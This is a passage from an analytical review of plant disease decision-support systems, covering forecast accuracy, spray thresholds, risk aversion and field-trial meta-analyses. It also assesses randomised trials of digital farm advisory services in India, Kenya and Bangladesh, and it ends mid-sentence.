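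Some newer models do much better. *Development and Validation of a Mechanistic, Weather-Based Model for Predicting Puccinia graminis* (2022) reports tests of a model for stem rust, another fungal disease of wheat. The model predicted seven of eight infections and gave two false alarms in 22 cases without infection. Infection occurred in 27% of all cases, 78% of those with a warning and about 5% of those without one. This is a good result, but with only eight infections, one more miss would have cut the sensitivity from 0.875 to 0.75.

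*A Mechanistic Weather-Driven Model for Ascochyta rabiei Infection and Disease Development* (2021) reports a larger test, of a model for a chickpea blight. The researchers put out 232 groups of bait plants and found infection in 128. The model missed 30 of these infections and gave 19 false alarms. When it predicted no infection, infection still occurred in 26% of cases. That looks too high to skip a spray under the invented costs, but both studies measured infection, which doesn't always lead to a damaging epidemic.

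### Why a missed epidemic costs more than a false alarm

In the invented example, a false alarm wastes a €40 spray. A missed epidemic costs the farmer €280, which is the €320 that spraying would have saved minus the €40 price of the spray. One missed epidemic therefore costs as much as seven false alarms.

Developers can reduce missed outbreaks by lowering the action threshold, but this leads to more unnecessary spraying. The original FAST trial on tomatoes showed the danger of setting the threshold too high. Yuen and Mila note that a threshold of zero in a points system for stem rot in oilseed rape would mean spraying every field.

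A lower warning threshold could make the hypothetical system worth following in the wetter region. Suppose it raises the sensitivity to 0.97 and cuts the specificity to 0.5. Following the system would then cost €85.04 where epidemics come in 60% of seasons, slightly less than always spraying. But where they come in 20% of seasons, the cost would rise from €39.20 to €41.68. A developer who sells the system in both regions should probably set a different threshold for each.

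An accurate warning is also worth little if it comes late. If the original system were just as accurate in the drier region, but its warnings came a day late and the spray prevented only 40% of the loss instead of 80%, the average cost of following it would rise to €68, compared with €56 for a farmer who always sprays on time. Testing only sensitivity and specificity wouldn't reveal this problem.

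### Risk aversion and insurance

Results in individual seasons can differ a lot from these averages. In the drier region, a farmer who follows the original system instead of always spraying saves €40 in 56 seasons out of 100. In 42 seasons it makes no difference, and in the other two the farmer is €280 worse off. Over ten seasons there is an 18% chance of at least one missed epidemic, which might be more than a farmer with a large loan can risk.

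Economists describe this reluctance as risk aversion. Ruett, Dalhaus and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing expected utility and profitability to support decision-making for disease control strategies*, use a standard approximation for the risk premium, the amount someone would pay to get rid of a risk:

*risk premium ≈ ½ × r × variance*

Here *r* measures how much the person dislikes risk, and the variance measures how widely the outcomes spread. Subtracting the premium from the average income gives the certainty equivalent, the fixed income the person would accept in place of the risky one. For costs, as in the invented example, the premium is added instead.

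Always spraying costs either €40 or €120, a variance of 1,024, while following the system costs between nothing and €400, a variance of about 4,640. If *r* is 0.005, the risk-adjusted costs are about €59 for always spraying and €51 for following the system. If *r* is 0.01, they are about €61 and €62, so this more cautious farmer would rather spray every season, even though spraying costs €16.80 more on average. A risk-averse farmer will also start spraying at a risk of disease below 12.5%.

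The approximation assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, but a rare €400 loss fits that curve poorly. Ruett and colleagues therefore used a version that counts only variation below the average.

One study examined German nurseries growing ornamental heather, where growers often spray as a precaution. Four growers and three advisers estimated the costs and benefits of inspecting plants more often and spraying only when the infection risk was high. In the simulations, switching to this strategy had a 68% chance of leaving an eight-hectare nursery better off over ten years, with an average gain of about €86,000. Strongly risk-averse growers would still prefer their current routine. These results rest on the growers' and advisers' estimates, not on measured profits.

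The team also looked at monitoring with a hyperspectral camera, which measures light in many narrow bands of colour. In earlier work, such a camera had distinguished healthy plants from stressed ones with 98.1% accuracy. Yet switching to it had an 85% chance of losing money, mainly because of the cost of the equipment and labour.

Ramsden and colleagues think some existing systems aren't cautious enough to protect farmers against occasional severe epidemics. A developer could respond by lowering the action threshold, but farmers would then spray more often. Farmers could also insure against losses from these epidemics.

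Ordinary crop insurance raises the spray threshold, because the farmer bears less of the damage. If an insurer paid half of any disease loss in the invented example, the threshold would double to 25%. The farmer would then skip some sprays that would save more than they cost.

A narrower policy could pay out only when the system missed an epidemic. In the drier region, a payment of €280 would leave the farmer no worse off than someone who had sprayed. The insurer would pay out in 2% of seasons, so the premium would be €5.60 per hectare before the insurer's costs and profit. The farmer would still save €16.80 on average compared with always spraying, without risking a €400 loss. The difficulty would be proving that the system gave no warning and that the farmer had entered the field details correctly.

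### Costs that fall on other people

In *The evidential basis of decision making in plant disease management*, Hughes describes the aim as the best predicted outcome at the end of the season, in revenue or another suitable measure. Revenue leaves out some of the harms of spraying. Fungicides can harm the people who apply them and can wash into streams. Each spray also favours strains of the disease that resist the fungicide, which makes later sprays less effective for the farmer and the neighbours. Ramsden and colleagues describe treating only as needed as a key strategy against resistance.

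Suppose each spray in the example does €20 of harm that the farmer doesn't pay for. The full cost of a spray is then €60, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 19%. In the wetter region, the chance of an epidemic when the system gave no warning was about 18%, so society would now be better off if the farmer followed the original system. But the farmer would still save money by spraying every season. A tax on fungicides or a subsidy for using the system could make following it the better choice for the farmer too.

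Spraying can also protect neighbours, because an untreated field of blighted potatoes produces spores that can infect other farms. A missed epidemic may therefore cost more than the farmer's own loss. For diseases that spread easily on the wind, this pushes the threshold for spraying back down, though it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Putting a value on a real system

Real disease doesn't divide neatly into epidemics and harmless seasons, and few systems come with a reliable estimate of their value. Helps, Van den Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating the value of agricultural pest management decision support*, developed a way to estimate that value from existing data, because large field trials are so expensive. Ramsden and colleagues, whose IPM Decisions project adopted the method, set out four steps:

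1. Estimate how disease levels vary between untreated fields, including how often severe outbreaks occur.
2. For each trial site, work out which sprays the system would have recommended.
3. Estimate how much yield the crop loses at each level of disease under any given spray programme.
4. Draw disease levels at random from the first step, and calculate the cost of the standard programme and of the system's programme for each.

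Repeating the last step many times gives the average saving or loss and the range around it, so a farmer can see how often the system would have lost money, and how much. The method can cover systems that guide the dose, the number of sprays or the date of the first spray, as well as those that only give infection alerts. It can also show whether a system from one country is likely to pay in another, if there are data on disease levels there.

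The results depend on the quality of the data. Ramsden and colleagues found that trials run for other purposes, such as comparing fungicides, are generally not ideal for testing a decision-support system. One possible reason is that researchers comparing fungicides tend to choose sites where they expect plenty of disease, which would make severe outbreaks look more common than they are.

US government economists estimated the value of a whole warning network for soybean rust, a fungal disease that reached the country in late 2004. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had a public warning website ready for the 2005 season. It mapped confirmed cases by county and forecast where the wind would carry spores. Some of the data came from about 900 small "sentinel" plots that inspectors checked at least once a week.

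USDA Economic Research Service's *The Value of Plant Disease Early-Warning Systems* (2006) compares three strategies for a farmer who has already planted:

| Strategy | Cost per acre | Yield loss if rust arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Spray a preventive fungicide | $25.63 | 1% |
| Monitor the field and spray a curative fungicide if rust appears | $6.71, plus $13.81 if rust appears | 7% |
| Do nothing | $0 | 25% |

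For a typical farm in the Corn Belt, the main soybean region, doing nothing was best if the risk of rust was below 19%, monitoring was best between 19% and 63%, and spraying a preventive fungicide was best above 63%. Without the option to monitor, the same figures would give a single threshold for spraying of about 39%. A forecast was worth most to farmers whose own estimate of the risk was close to 19% or 63%, because it was most likely to change what they did.

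The economists didn't know how accurate the new forecasts were, so they calculated their value at three levels of quality. If the forecasts resolved 20% of farmers' uncertainty about infection, they were worth $11 million to soybean growers in 2005. At 50% they were worth $114 million, and at 80%, $299 million. The network cost between $2.6 million and almost $5 million, so it would have paid for itself even at 20%, though it might not have with a much worse forecast. In four regions, the 20% forecast was worth nothing because it wouldn't have changed the best decision.

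Risk aversion had a fairly small effect. For strongly risk-averse farmers in the Corn Belt, the value of a low-quality forecast rose from $0.22 to $0.37 per acre, while the value of a high-quality one fell from $6.01 to $4.89.

Rust did little damage to the 2005 crop, and some people questioned whether the network had been worth the money. The USDA Economic Research Service replied that nobody could have known this in advance, and that a reliable all-clear also has value because it saves farmers from spraying unnecessarily. This is right in principle, but the benefit depends on how worried farmers already were. The economists assumed that Corn Belt farmers put the risk of infection at 55%. If most of them had thought it was only a few percent, they wouldn't have sprayed even without the all-clear, so it would have saved them very little.

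The estimate also leaves out a benefit of spraying. In 2005, fields that received fungicide but never had rust yielded more than unsprayed fields, apparently because the fungicide controlled other problems. A false alarm about rust may therefore have cost some farmers less than the full price of the spray.

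## Do field trials show that farmers can spray less without losing crop?

Field trials often show that farmers can spray less without losing crop, if they would otherwise spray on a fixed routine. In most trials, plots sprayed on the advice of a decision-support system received much less fungicide than routinely sprayed plots, sometimes only half as much. They had slightly more disease but no clear loss of yield. There is less evidence on profit, which few trials measured, and on severe seasons, when a missed epidemic does the most damage.

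### Eighty experiments

The most detailed comparison is a meta-analysis, a statistical study that pools the results of earlier experiments. Lázaro, Makowski and Vicent (2021), in *Decision support systems halve fungicide use compared to calendar-based strategies*, screened 1,291 records and kept 22 publications, which covered 80 experiments. Each experiment included untreated plants, at least one calendar programme and at least one DSS programme, for a total of 99 calendar and 149 DSS programmes.

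Of the 80 experiments, 56 took place in the United States or Canada, 19 in Europe and five in Brazil. The crops were wheat, asparagus, lettuce, strawberries, tomatoes, apples, pears, grapes and mandarins. Nearly a third of the DSS programmes used TOM-CAST. None of the experiments were on potatoes, so the analysis doesn't cover late blight.

The researchers measured the incidence of disease on leaves, fruits or other plant parts. Calendar spraying typically cut incidence to about 16% of the untreated level, and DSS spraying cut it to about 22%. If half the fruit on untreated plants were diseased, that would mean roughly 8% with a calendar and 11% with a DSS. The DSS programmes therefore controlled disease slightly less well, but with fewer sprays:

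| Number of sprays | Calendar | DSS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Median | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| Upper quartile | 10 | 6 | 40% |

"Halve" in the paper's title is thus a little generous. To compare programmes with different numbers of sprays, Lázaro and colleagues used a model of this form:

*log-odds of disease = starting level in that experiment + number of sprays × effect of each spray*

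The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds that a leaf or fruit is diseased. Calendar sprays and DSS sprays have separate effects, each of which can vary between experiments.

In an invented example, half the fruit would be diseased without treatment. Each calendar spray cuts the odds of disease by 25%, and each DSS spray cuts them by 35% because it is better timed. Eight calendar sprays would leave 9% of the fruit diseased, four DSS sprays would leave 15%, and four calendar sprays would leave 24%.

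In the real data, DSS sprays worked at least as well as the same number of calendar sprays, and up to 5.5 percentage points better. The researchers then estimated the effect of halving calendar programmes of 2 to 20 sprays. With a DSS, estimated disease incidence rose by at most 5.1% compared with the full programme. The researchers' summary, *Reducing the use of pesticides by 50%, an achievable goal* (Springer Nature Communities), describes a much greater rise from halving the number of sprays without a DSS.

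The 5.1% is the absolute difference between two incidences, in percentage points, as Communications Earth & Environment's *Peer Review File* (2021) explains. A rise from 10% to 15.1% would therefore count as 5.1%, even though disease would have increased by about half. The 5.1% is also the largest average rise that the model estimated, so the rise in a single field could be larger.

The halving result is less solid than the spray counts. The experiments didn't have to include a half-length calendar, so the comparison depends heavily on the model, which assumes that every spray in a programme lowers the log-odds by the same amount. Some of the apparent advantage of DSS sprays could also come from the weather, because a DSS recommends few sprays in a dry season, when there is less disease anyway, while calendar sprays go on regardless. Giving each experiment its own starting level should remove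 much of this bias, but perhaps not all.

Lázaro and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on the continent or the type of crop, pathogen or fungicide, and found no clear sign that they did. They couldn't check the effect of climate because there were too few experiments in each climate type.

### From disease to yield and profit

Incidence is only a rough guide to what a grower earns. It counts a leaf with one spot the same as a leaf that is nearly dead, and a blemish that ruins an apple for the fresh market may not matter on a tomato grown for paste.

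The journal's editor and one of the reviewers therefore asked for yield data. The researchers replied that so few of the papers reported yields that they could not analyse even one crop. They also did no economic analysis, which they said would need more data on costs such as machinery and labour, and on changes in crop prices.

This gap of 5.1 percentage points can lose a grower more money than the skipped sprays save. In an invented example, an orchard produces 40 tonnes of apples per hectare, and an extra 5.1% of them, about two tonnes, are blemished. If blemished apples sell for €300 less per tonne, the grower loses about €610 per hectare, while skipping five sprays at €60 each saves only €300. If the price difference were €100 per tonne, the grower would come out ahead.

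The reviewer also noted that some farmers use fungicides for their effects on plant growth, hoping for higher yields even without disease. If this works, comparing only disease levels misses a benefit of spraying more often. The reply was that EU law allows fungicide sprays only against disease or the risk of it.

*Can Decision Support Systems Help Improve the Sustainable Use of Fungicides* (Prahl, Klink and colleagues, 2022) reports wheat trials that measured yield at three sites in northern Germany from 2019 to 2021. The trials compared a routine programme based on growth stages with three decision-support systems: the IPM Wheat Model, developed by academic researchers; ISIP, a public advisory system; and xarvio Field Manager, a commercial product. They used one highly susceptible wheat variety and one moderately susceptible one.

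The systems cut fungicide use by up to 50%, with no statistically significant yield loss in either variety. Disease control was slightly worse than under the routine programme, but the researchers considered the difference tolerable. Each skipped treatment would have saved about €6 to €66 per hectare in fungicide, depending on the product.

A loss that isn't statistically significant can still be real, but the trial's economic results suggest that any loss was small. Prahl and colleagues calculated break-even points, which appear to be the wheat prices above which the routine programme would have earned more than each DSS. They range from €55 to €126 per 100 kg, far more than wheat normally sells for. If a DSS saved €80 per hectare and the break-even price was €100 per 100 kg, for example, the routine programme would have produced only 80 kg more wheat per hectare, about 1% of an eight-tonne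 crop.

Ramsden and colleagues describe a smaller comparison in seven Swedish wheat fields. Some plots followed the Danish humidity model for septoria and received either no fungicide or half a standard dose (a TFI of 0 or 0.5). Others followed one of four programmes based on growth stages. The heaviest programme, with a TFI of 1.2, was consistently the least profitable.

This result is good evidence against the heaviest programme, but weaker evidence for the model. Where the model recommended no fungicide, its plots received the same treatment as the untreated ones, so a farmer who never sprayed would have done equally well there. Where it recommended half a dose, a lighter routine might also have matched it.

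Two British growers tried a system for powdery mildew of strawberries alongside their usual spraying. According to *Use of a real-time decision support system to give accurate timings*, the grower in England saved four sprays and £216 per hectare, and the grower in Scotland saved three sprays and £275 per hectare. Leaf samples showed no mildew all season, which is a good outcome but means the trials can't show how well the system works when the disease appears.

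### Scaling the savings up to Europe

A second meta-analysis looked at pesticide use and yield as well as disease. It came from IPMWORKS, an EU project that runs a network of demonstration farms. Ramsden and colleagues report that it drew on 10 papers about wheat, 31 about potatoes and 24 about grapes, out of 769 studies dating from 1983 to 2020. The papers compared a DSS with standard farm practice, and those on wheat and potatoes also gave yields. The potato papers help fill the gap left by Lázaro and colleagues.

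Ramsden and colleagues also report estimates of how much pesticide the EU would save each year if more of its farmland used a DSS:

| Extra share of crop area using a DSS | Wheat | Potatoes | Grapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,800 tonnes | 1,700 tonnes | 5,700 tonnes |
| 50% | 3,600 tonnes | 3,400 tonnes | 11,500 tonnes |

If farms on half the area switched, pesticide use on the three crops would fall by 24% and pesticide costs by 28%, or €4 billion a year. Ramsden and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis needed "a number of simplifying assumptions", and two can be inferred from the figures. To produce a 24% cut overall, the farms that switch must reduce their pesticide use by about 48% on average. Doubling the area also doubles the savings, so the last farms to switch would have to save as much as the first. Both assumptions seem optimistic, because some farmers already spray sparingly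 and have less to cut.

The estimate of money saved may also be too high. It comes to about €216 per kilogram of pesticide. The fungicides in the German wheat trial cost roughly €42 to €251 per kilogram of active ingredient, so €216 would be a high price for an average product. The estimate may include labour and fuel, which would make it more plausible.

### Do farmers really spray by the calendar?

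A DSS can save many sprays compared with a calendar programme but very few compared with what a farmer already does. Suppose a calendar programme has ten sprays, and an experienced farmer who watches the weather sprays seven times. A DSS that recommends six sprays saves 40% compared with the calendar and 14% compared with the farmer.

Some evidence suggests that the calendar programmes in trials are realistic. *Comparison of Frequentist and Bayesian Meta-Analysis Models* (Lázaro, Makowski and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of 67 experiments, notes that researchers usually based these programmes on standard practice. For wheat, *Evaluation of Integrated Pest Management Systems for the Control of Fungal Diseases* describes spraying by growth stage as common on farms. But the publications that tested TOM-CAST on tomatoes date from 1996 and 1997, and the asparagus trial took place in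 1983, so today's growers may use different products, varieties and spray intervals.

A survey of real farms gives a better baseline. *Decision models for the integrated use of fungicides on wheat*, from the UK's farm levy board, AHDB, summarises a test of four systems at six sites over three seasons. The researchers compared each system's disease control and fungicide costs with survey data from commercial crops. They concluded that better information on disease risk could substantially reduce growers' cost of producing a tonne of wheat.

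The same researchers thought that models for single diseases were unsuitable for commercial use. Wheat growers usually have several diseases to control, and one fungicide may work against more than one of them. If a septoria model predicts no need to spray, the farmer may still have to spray against rust, which cancels the saving. The German trial was a more realistic test of its three systems because researchers there assessed six diseases.

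Chen and colleagues also used a survey as their baseline when they estimated how much less growers around Bordeaux could spray their vineyards. Growers there treated their vines against downy mildew an average of 7.9 times in 2010 and 10.1 times in 2013. The researchers simulated a rule under which a grower would wait for the first symptoms and then spray only if the risk of a severe attack was above a chosen threshold. After the first spray, the grower would repeat the treatment every two weeks until late August. They estimated the risk with a model based only on the date when symptoms appeared.

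| When the grower starts spraying | Average treatments | Saving compared with 2010 | Saving compared with 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first symptoms, whatever the risk | 5.1 | 35% | 50% |
| At the first symptoms, if the risk is above 50% | 3.7 | 53% | 63% |
| At the first symptoms, if the risk is above 75% | 1.5 | 81% | 85% |

Most of the saving at the 50% threshold comes from waiting for symptoms, which doesn't require a forecast. Waiting removes 5.0 treatments compared with 2013 and 2.8 compared with 2010, and the model removes another 1.4 in both cases. A grower could get at least two thirds of this saving by inspecting the vines often and spraying at the first sign of disease.

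Nobody sprayed a vineyard according to this rule, so the study can't show what would happen to the grapes. The researchers calculated the number of treatments from records of untreated vines and assumed that growers could safely leave the low-risk vineyards unsprayed. The model defines a "severe" attack as one above the regional median, which was only 3% of the leaf area. Some vineyards below that threshold might still have had enough disease on the grapes to lose money, and some above it might not have needed all their sprays.

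Chen and colleagues cite two Italian studies that support the general idea. In one, a warning system cut the number of fungicide applications by a median of 54% compared with the standard schedule. In the other, organic growers who waited for the first symptoms controlled the disease with almost half as many applications as usual. Chen and colleagues still call for more experiments, because few people have tested how risky it is to delay the first spray.

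### Mild and severe seasons

The Bordeaux savings would also vary from year to year. By early to mid-June, fewer than a quarter of the untreated plots had symptoms in 2010, 2011 and 2016, but all of them did in 2014, 2015 and 2018. Waiting for symptoms before spraying would therefore save much less in a year like 2018. The simulated averages cover all nine seasons from 2010 to 2018, while the survey figures cover only two of them, so the percentages partly reflect differences between years.

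A DSS can easily look good in a mild season, when leaving out a spray does little harm. Ramsden and colleagues present the Swedish results as a case where the system gave growers the confidence not to spray when there was little disease. That confidence is useful, but the results don't show whether the system would recommend enough fungicide in a year with severe disease.

The German trial was a harder test because each site had three to seven spells of weather suitable for septoria infection per season, and one variety was highly susceptible. However, the trial covered only nine combinations of site and year.

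That is too few to detect rare failures reliably. Suppose a system misses a damaging epidemic in 2% of seasons, as in the invented example in the previous section. If every site and year were independent, nine site-years would have a 17% chance of including at least one missed epidemic, and the seven Swedish fields would have a 13% chance. The real chances would be lower because fields in the same region share much of their weather. A system can therefore do well in a typical trial and still have a flaw that costs farmers a lot of money.

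A larger collection of trials is more likely to include such an epidemic. With 80 independent experiments, the chance would be about 80%. But one bad result among 80 has little effect on the average, so researchers would need to report the worst results as well as the average. Helps and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers often test their systems at only a few sites over a few seasons.

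The UK wheat researchers found that a fixed programme could pay for itself across a range of sites and seasons, but only by using more fungicide than the average crop needed. The extra sprays protect the farmer against an occasional severe loss. A farmer who replaces them with a DSS is relying on the system to identify the years when they are needed.

For late blight, the savings may be smaller. Vandermoere and colleagues report 11.7% fewer fungicide applications with their Belgian warning service, though the figure varied a lot between years. This is well below the 43% in the meta-analysis, but the two figures may not have the same baseline. A smaller saving would make sense because late blight spreads fast, so a good system should recommend frequent sprays whenever the risk is high.

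### Who ran the trials

Many of the people testing these systems also have a stake in them. Klink and Verreet, two of the researchers in the German trial, had helped develop the IPM Wheat Model. Their results are more convincing because two systems from other organisations also cut fungicide use without a significant loss of yield. The comparison in Sweden was part of the Board of Agriculture's annual fungicide trials, but the team that reported it runs the IPM Decisions platform, which hosts the model.

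This can affect the results even when developers are honest. They know which sites and thresholds suit their system, and they can notice a faulty sensor or a wrong setting that an ordinary user would miss. They are also more likely to follow the advice exactly. Ramsden and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test new models, and existing models in new regions, against clear standards.

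### Photo-triggered spraying in Indian maize

Two recent Indian trials show how a poor choice of comparison can make a DSS look better than the evidence justifies. The same core team built both systems, which use an image-recognition model to examine a photo of a maize leaf and a web app to give advice on fungicides. *Artificial intelligence–Driven detection and decision support system for precision management* (Jadesha, Dhole and Deepak, 2026) reports the trial of a system for downy mildew. *Integrating deep learning and field validation into a decision support system* (Jadesha, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of one for northern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that kills patches of leaf.

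Each trial ran in 2023 and 2024 and had 12 treated and 12 untreated plots. The averages over the two years look impressive:

| | Treated plots | Untreated plots |
|---|---|---|
| **Downy mildew trial** | | |
| Disease incidence | 4.2% | 76.9% |
| Yield per hectare | 7.8 tonnes | 2.3 tonnes |
| Benefit for each rupee of cost | 3.46 | 1.16 |
| **Leaf blight trial** | | |
| Disease index 30 days after spraying | 6.8% | 67.4% |
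| Yield per hectare | 8.6 tonnes | 6.0 tonnes |
| Benefit for each rupee of cost | 2.49 | 1.58 |

These results show that the fungicides worked, but not that the app helped, because neither trial had plots where a farmer used the same fungicides without the app. A farmer who sprayed on a fixed date, or when the first spots appeared, might have had the same yield.

Another problem with the downy mildew trial is that the treated plots received both a fungicide seed treatment and a later leaf spray, while the untreated plots received neither. Jadesha and colleagues write that fungicide use began only after the system had confirmed the disease from a photo. That can't be true of the seed treatment, which has to be applied before sowing, when there are no leaves to photograph. The seed treatment could account for much of the difference between the plots, and its effect can't be separated from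 the spray's in this trial.

In both studies, the researchers trained the image model on photos from the 2023 and 2024 seasons, the same seasons as the field trials. The finished models therefore can't have guided the spraying in 2023, though earlier versions might have.

In the leaf blight trial, Jadesha and colleagues report that they sprayed when symptoms first appeared, and don't mention using the app to choose the date. They nevertheless conclude that systems like theirs can do much better than calendar spraying or spraying in reaction to disease. The trial had no plots sprayed on a calendar schedule, and spraying at the first symptoms is itself a reaction to disease. The reported yield gain of 35% is also wrong, since the yields in the table imply 43%.

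A fairer trial of the downy mildew app would add at least three kinds of plot, all with the seed treatment: some with no spray, some sprayed on a fixed date, and some sprayed whenever an experienced grower thought it necessary. The app would be worth using if its plots produced the same yield with fewer sprays, or a higher yield with the same number. Neither Indian paper reports how many sprays its app saved.

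## Do digital advisory services raise yields and incomes on working farms?

Digital advice seems to raise yields on working farms by a few per cent on average. The evidence on income is much weaker, because farm profits vary so much that changes in them are hard to measure even in large trials. Most of the trials took place on small farms in Asia and Africa, and agronomists wrote the advice in the largest ones.

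### Why advice does less on a farm than on a plot

In a plot trial, the researchers receive every warning, trust it, and have a sprayer and the right fungicide ready. On a working farm, the farmer may miss the call, may not understand or trust the message, or may not have the money to act on it before the infection starts.

In an invented example, following the advice properly would raise yields by 10%. If 60% of farmers receive the advice, 60% of those understand and believe it, and half of those can afford to carry it out, only 18% of farmers follow it. The average yield then rises by 1.8%. A plot trial would correctly measure a 10% gain, and a farm trial would correctly measure 1.8%.

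A randomised farm trial uses a lottery to choose which farmers or villages are offered the service. Researchers then usually compare everyone who was offered it, including farmers who never listened to a message, with everyone who wasn't. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because farmers who sign up may already be richer, better educated or more worried about their crop.

Farmers also share advice with each other. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) describes a trial in Pakistan where farmers adjusted to weather forecasts that only their neighbours had received. If advice reaches the comparison group, that group benefits too and the service looks less effective than it is. Many researchers therefore randomise whole villages instead of individual farmers.

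### Voice messages for rice farmers in Odisha

Ama Krushi is a free phone service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which they invited a randomly chosen half of 13,675 rice farmers to join.

The service sent a recorded message about once a week, on topics from choosing seed to storing the harvest. Government agronomists reviewed and updated the messages, and software matched them to each farmer's location, type of land and sowing method. Farmers could also record a question and get a recorded answer from a local agronomist within a few days. When many farmers in an area asked about the same pest, everyone there got advice on it.

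Of the invited farmers, 94% listened to at least some advice in the first season and 84% did in the second. The average farmer picked up 55% of the calls in the first season and spent 27 minutes listening to them. Only 4% asked a question.

The follow-up surveys covered 5,204 of the farmers, 80% of whom answered at least one. The table compares farmers who had access to the service with those who did not.

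| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Rice yield per hectare | +1.7% |
| Total rice harvest | +4.1% |
| Chance of losing any of the crop | −4.9% |
| Chance of losing more than half the crop | −9.6% |
| Chance of losing more than half to pests or disease | −26% |
| Chance of losing more than half to weather other than floods | −24% |

The first two rows average two seasons. The others come from the second season alone, because the first survey didn't ask about losses.

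Among farmers without the Ama Krushi service, 21% lost more than half their crop in the second season, so a reduction of 9.6% means that about two farmers in every 100 avoided a severe loss. But where a river burst its banks early in the season, 45% of farmers without the service lost more than half their rice, and farmers with it did no better. The service had no advance information about the flood, and there may have been little a farmer could do.

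The fall in losses to pests and disease is the most relevant result for disease advice, but it is hard to interpret. Farmers identified the cause of the loss themselves, and the survey grouped insects and diseases together. The messages also covered seed, fertiliser and sowing time, any of which could have made the crop more resilient.

The harvest rose more than twice as much as the yield. Harvest is yield multiplied by area, so the farmers must have planted slightly more rice, although the average increase was too small to be statistically significant. Farmers whose yields had started below the local average did plant significantly more, and in the first season the extra land could explain about 60% of their extra harvest. For them, the service may have worked partly by making rice seem worth planting rather than by helping them grow it better.

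### Can the survey answers be trusted?

Farmers who have had a year of free advice may feel obliged to report a good harvest, so Cole and colleagues also estimated yields for all 13,675 farmers from satellite images. They trained a model on rice that field staff had cut and weighed, then applied it to the largest rice plot near each farmer's home.

The satellite estimates showed a small gain in the first season and none in the second. This casts some doubt on the survey results, though the satellite measure also has problems. Its typical error was 1,194 kg per hectare, compared with an average yield of 3,227 kg in the training data. The plots averaged only 0.14 hectares, less than 15% of a farmer's rice land. The researchers mapped the plot boundaries before the first season, so if a farmer planted a different part of the plot in the second, the satellite would have measured the wrong ground.

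Cole and colleagues think changes in plot boundaries explain the mismatch between the farmers' reported yields and the satellite estimates. When they recalculated the reported yields using the old boundaries, the results matched the satellite estimates. This makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't prove that the reported gain in the second season was real.

Two of the four researchers worked for Precision Development, the nonprofit that built the service, and a third sat on its board. However, the team published its analysis plan before collecting the first follow-up data, which limited its freedom to pick favourable results.

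### A cheap service with a small effect on income

Cole and colleagues collected data on costs and sales only in the first season, from 1,929 farmers. Their best estimate was that the service raised rice profits by 4.2%, or about 330 rupees ($4). The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1,493 rupees to an increase of 2,146 rupees, roughly −$20 to +$29. They say they would have needed a sample about ten times larger to measure profits precisely.

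The Innovation Commission, a group based at the University of Chicago, reports that the service raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer on average, and by $30 to $47 in areas with excess rain, but it doesn't mention that the average effect could be zero or negative.

In 2021, heavy rain flooded rice fields in part of the study area. Farmers there who had the service harvested 9.4% more than those who didn't and made about $30 more profit. The difference in harvest was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons, but the difference in profit wasn't.

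Even so, Ama Krushi may be good value because it costs so little. In an average year, about 6% of Odisha's farmers get rain this heavy. If each of them gains $30 and nobody else gains anything, the benefit averages $1.80 per user. The yearly cost had fallen below $0.20 per user by 2023. Cole and colleagues estimate that the long-run benefits are about ten times the cost. But $1.80 is about 1% of what a farmer in the study earned from rice in a season, so a government could reasonably pay for the service even though most farmers would hardly notice the difference in their income.

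### Does advice based on a farmer's own photos work better?

Ama Krushi sent the same message to many farmers with similar land. Advice based on a farmer's own crop ought to be more useful, and it is one of the main selling points of photo apps and chatbots. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) tested this idea in 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024, *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*).

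In half the villages, agronomists sent each farmer advice based on smartphone pictures of their field. In the other half, farmers got standard advice for the crop's growth stage. Both groups were supposed to get one message every 14 days over three seasons. In India the farmers took the pictures themselves, and in Kenya one trained "champion farmer" per village took them for everyone.

The photo service's personalised advice did no better than the standard advice on yields, crop damage or income. In the villages with standard advice, 44% of farmers said the messages were tailored to their crop's needs, and the photo service didn't raise that share.

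However, the two countries tested rather different things:

| | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Invited farmers who joined | 10–27% | About 70–80% (maize) |
| Personalised messages that dealt with a problem in the photos | 0–7% | 55–87% (maize) |
| Difference in yield from standard advice | −2.3% | −3.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | −6.5% to +1.9% | −19% to +12% |

(I calculated the last two rows from the published estimates and standard errors.)

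In India, the trial was precise enough to make a gain of more than about 2% unlikely. But few farmers joined, and hardly any of the personalised messages addressed a problem in the field. For wheat, two thirds of them contained no advice and mostly told farmers that the crop looked fine. In Kenya, most messages dealt with a visible problem, but the yield estimate is so imprecise that even a 10% gain is possible. The trial shows that this service wasn't worth its extra cost, but it is weaker evidence against tailored advice in general.

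The trial also can't show whether the standard advice helped, because every village got some kind of advice. If both kinds had raised yields by 5%, the trial would have found no difference between them.

Ceballos and colleagues think that getting farmers to engage with advice matters more than personalising it. Only about 60% of the farmers who reported getting messages said they understood them, and in Kenya the main reason for not understanding was difficulty reading. Farmers who read at least a quarter of their messages had a better opinion of the advice than similar farmers who read fewer or none, and in India they also scored higher on a knowledge test.

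This comparison isn't randomised, though, and keen farmers probably both read more and know more. The same data show how misleading such comparisons can be. In India, farmers who received more messages reported lower yields and more crop damage. The messages are unlikely to have harmed the crops. More likely, farmers with struggling crops were more interested in getting advice.

### Blight alerts in Bangladesh

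GEOPOTATO, the late blight service in Bangladesh, is much more like the weather-based systems in the field trials. One model tracks the potato crop's growth and another tracks the blight pathogen. When the models predict an outbreak while the crop is vulnerable, the service sends the farmer a text and a voice message in the local dialect with instructions to spray a protectant fungicide within three days.

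Zachary Barnett-Howell, an economist then at Yale University, ran a randomised trial of the alerts in the Rangpur region during the 2019–20 season. The trial's registration, Barnett-Howell's *Information and farming practices in Bangladesh* (2020), planned for 2,500 farmers in 415 villages:

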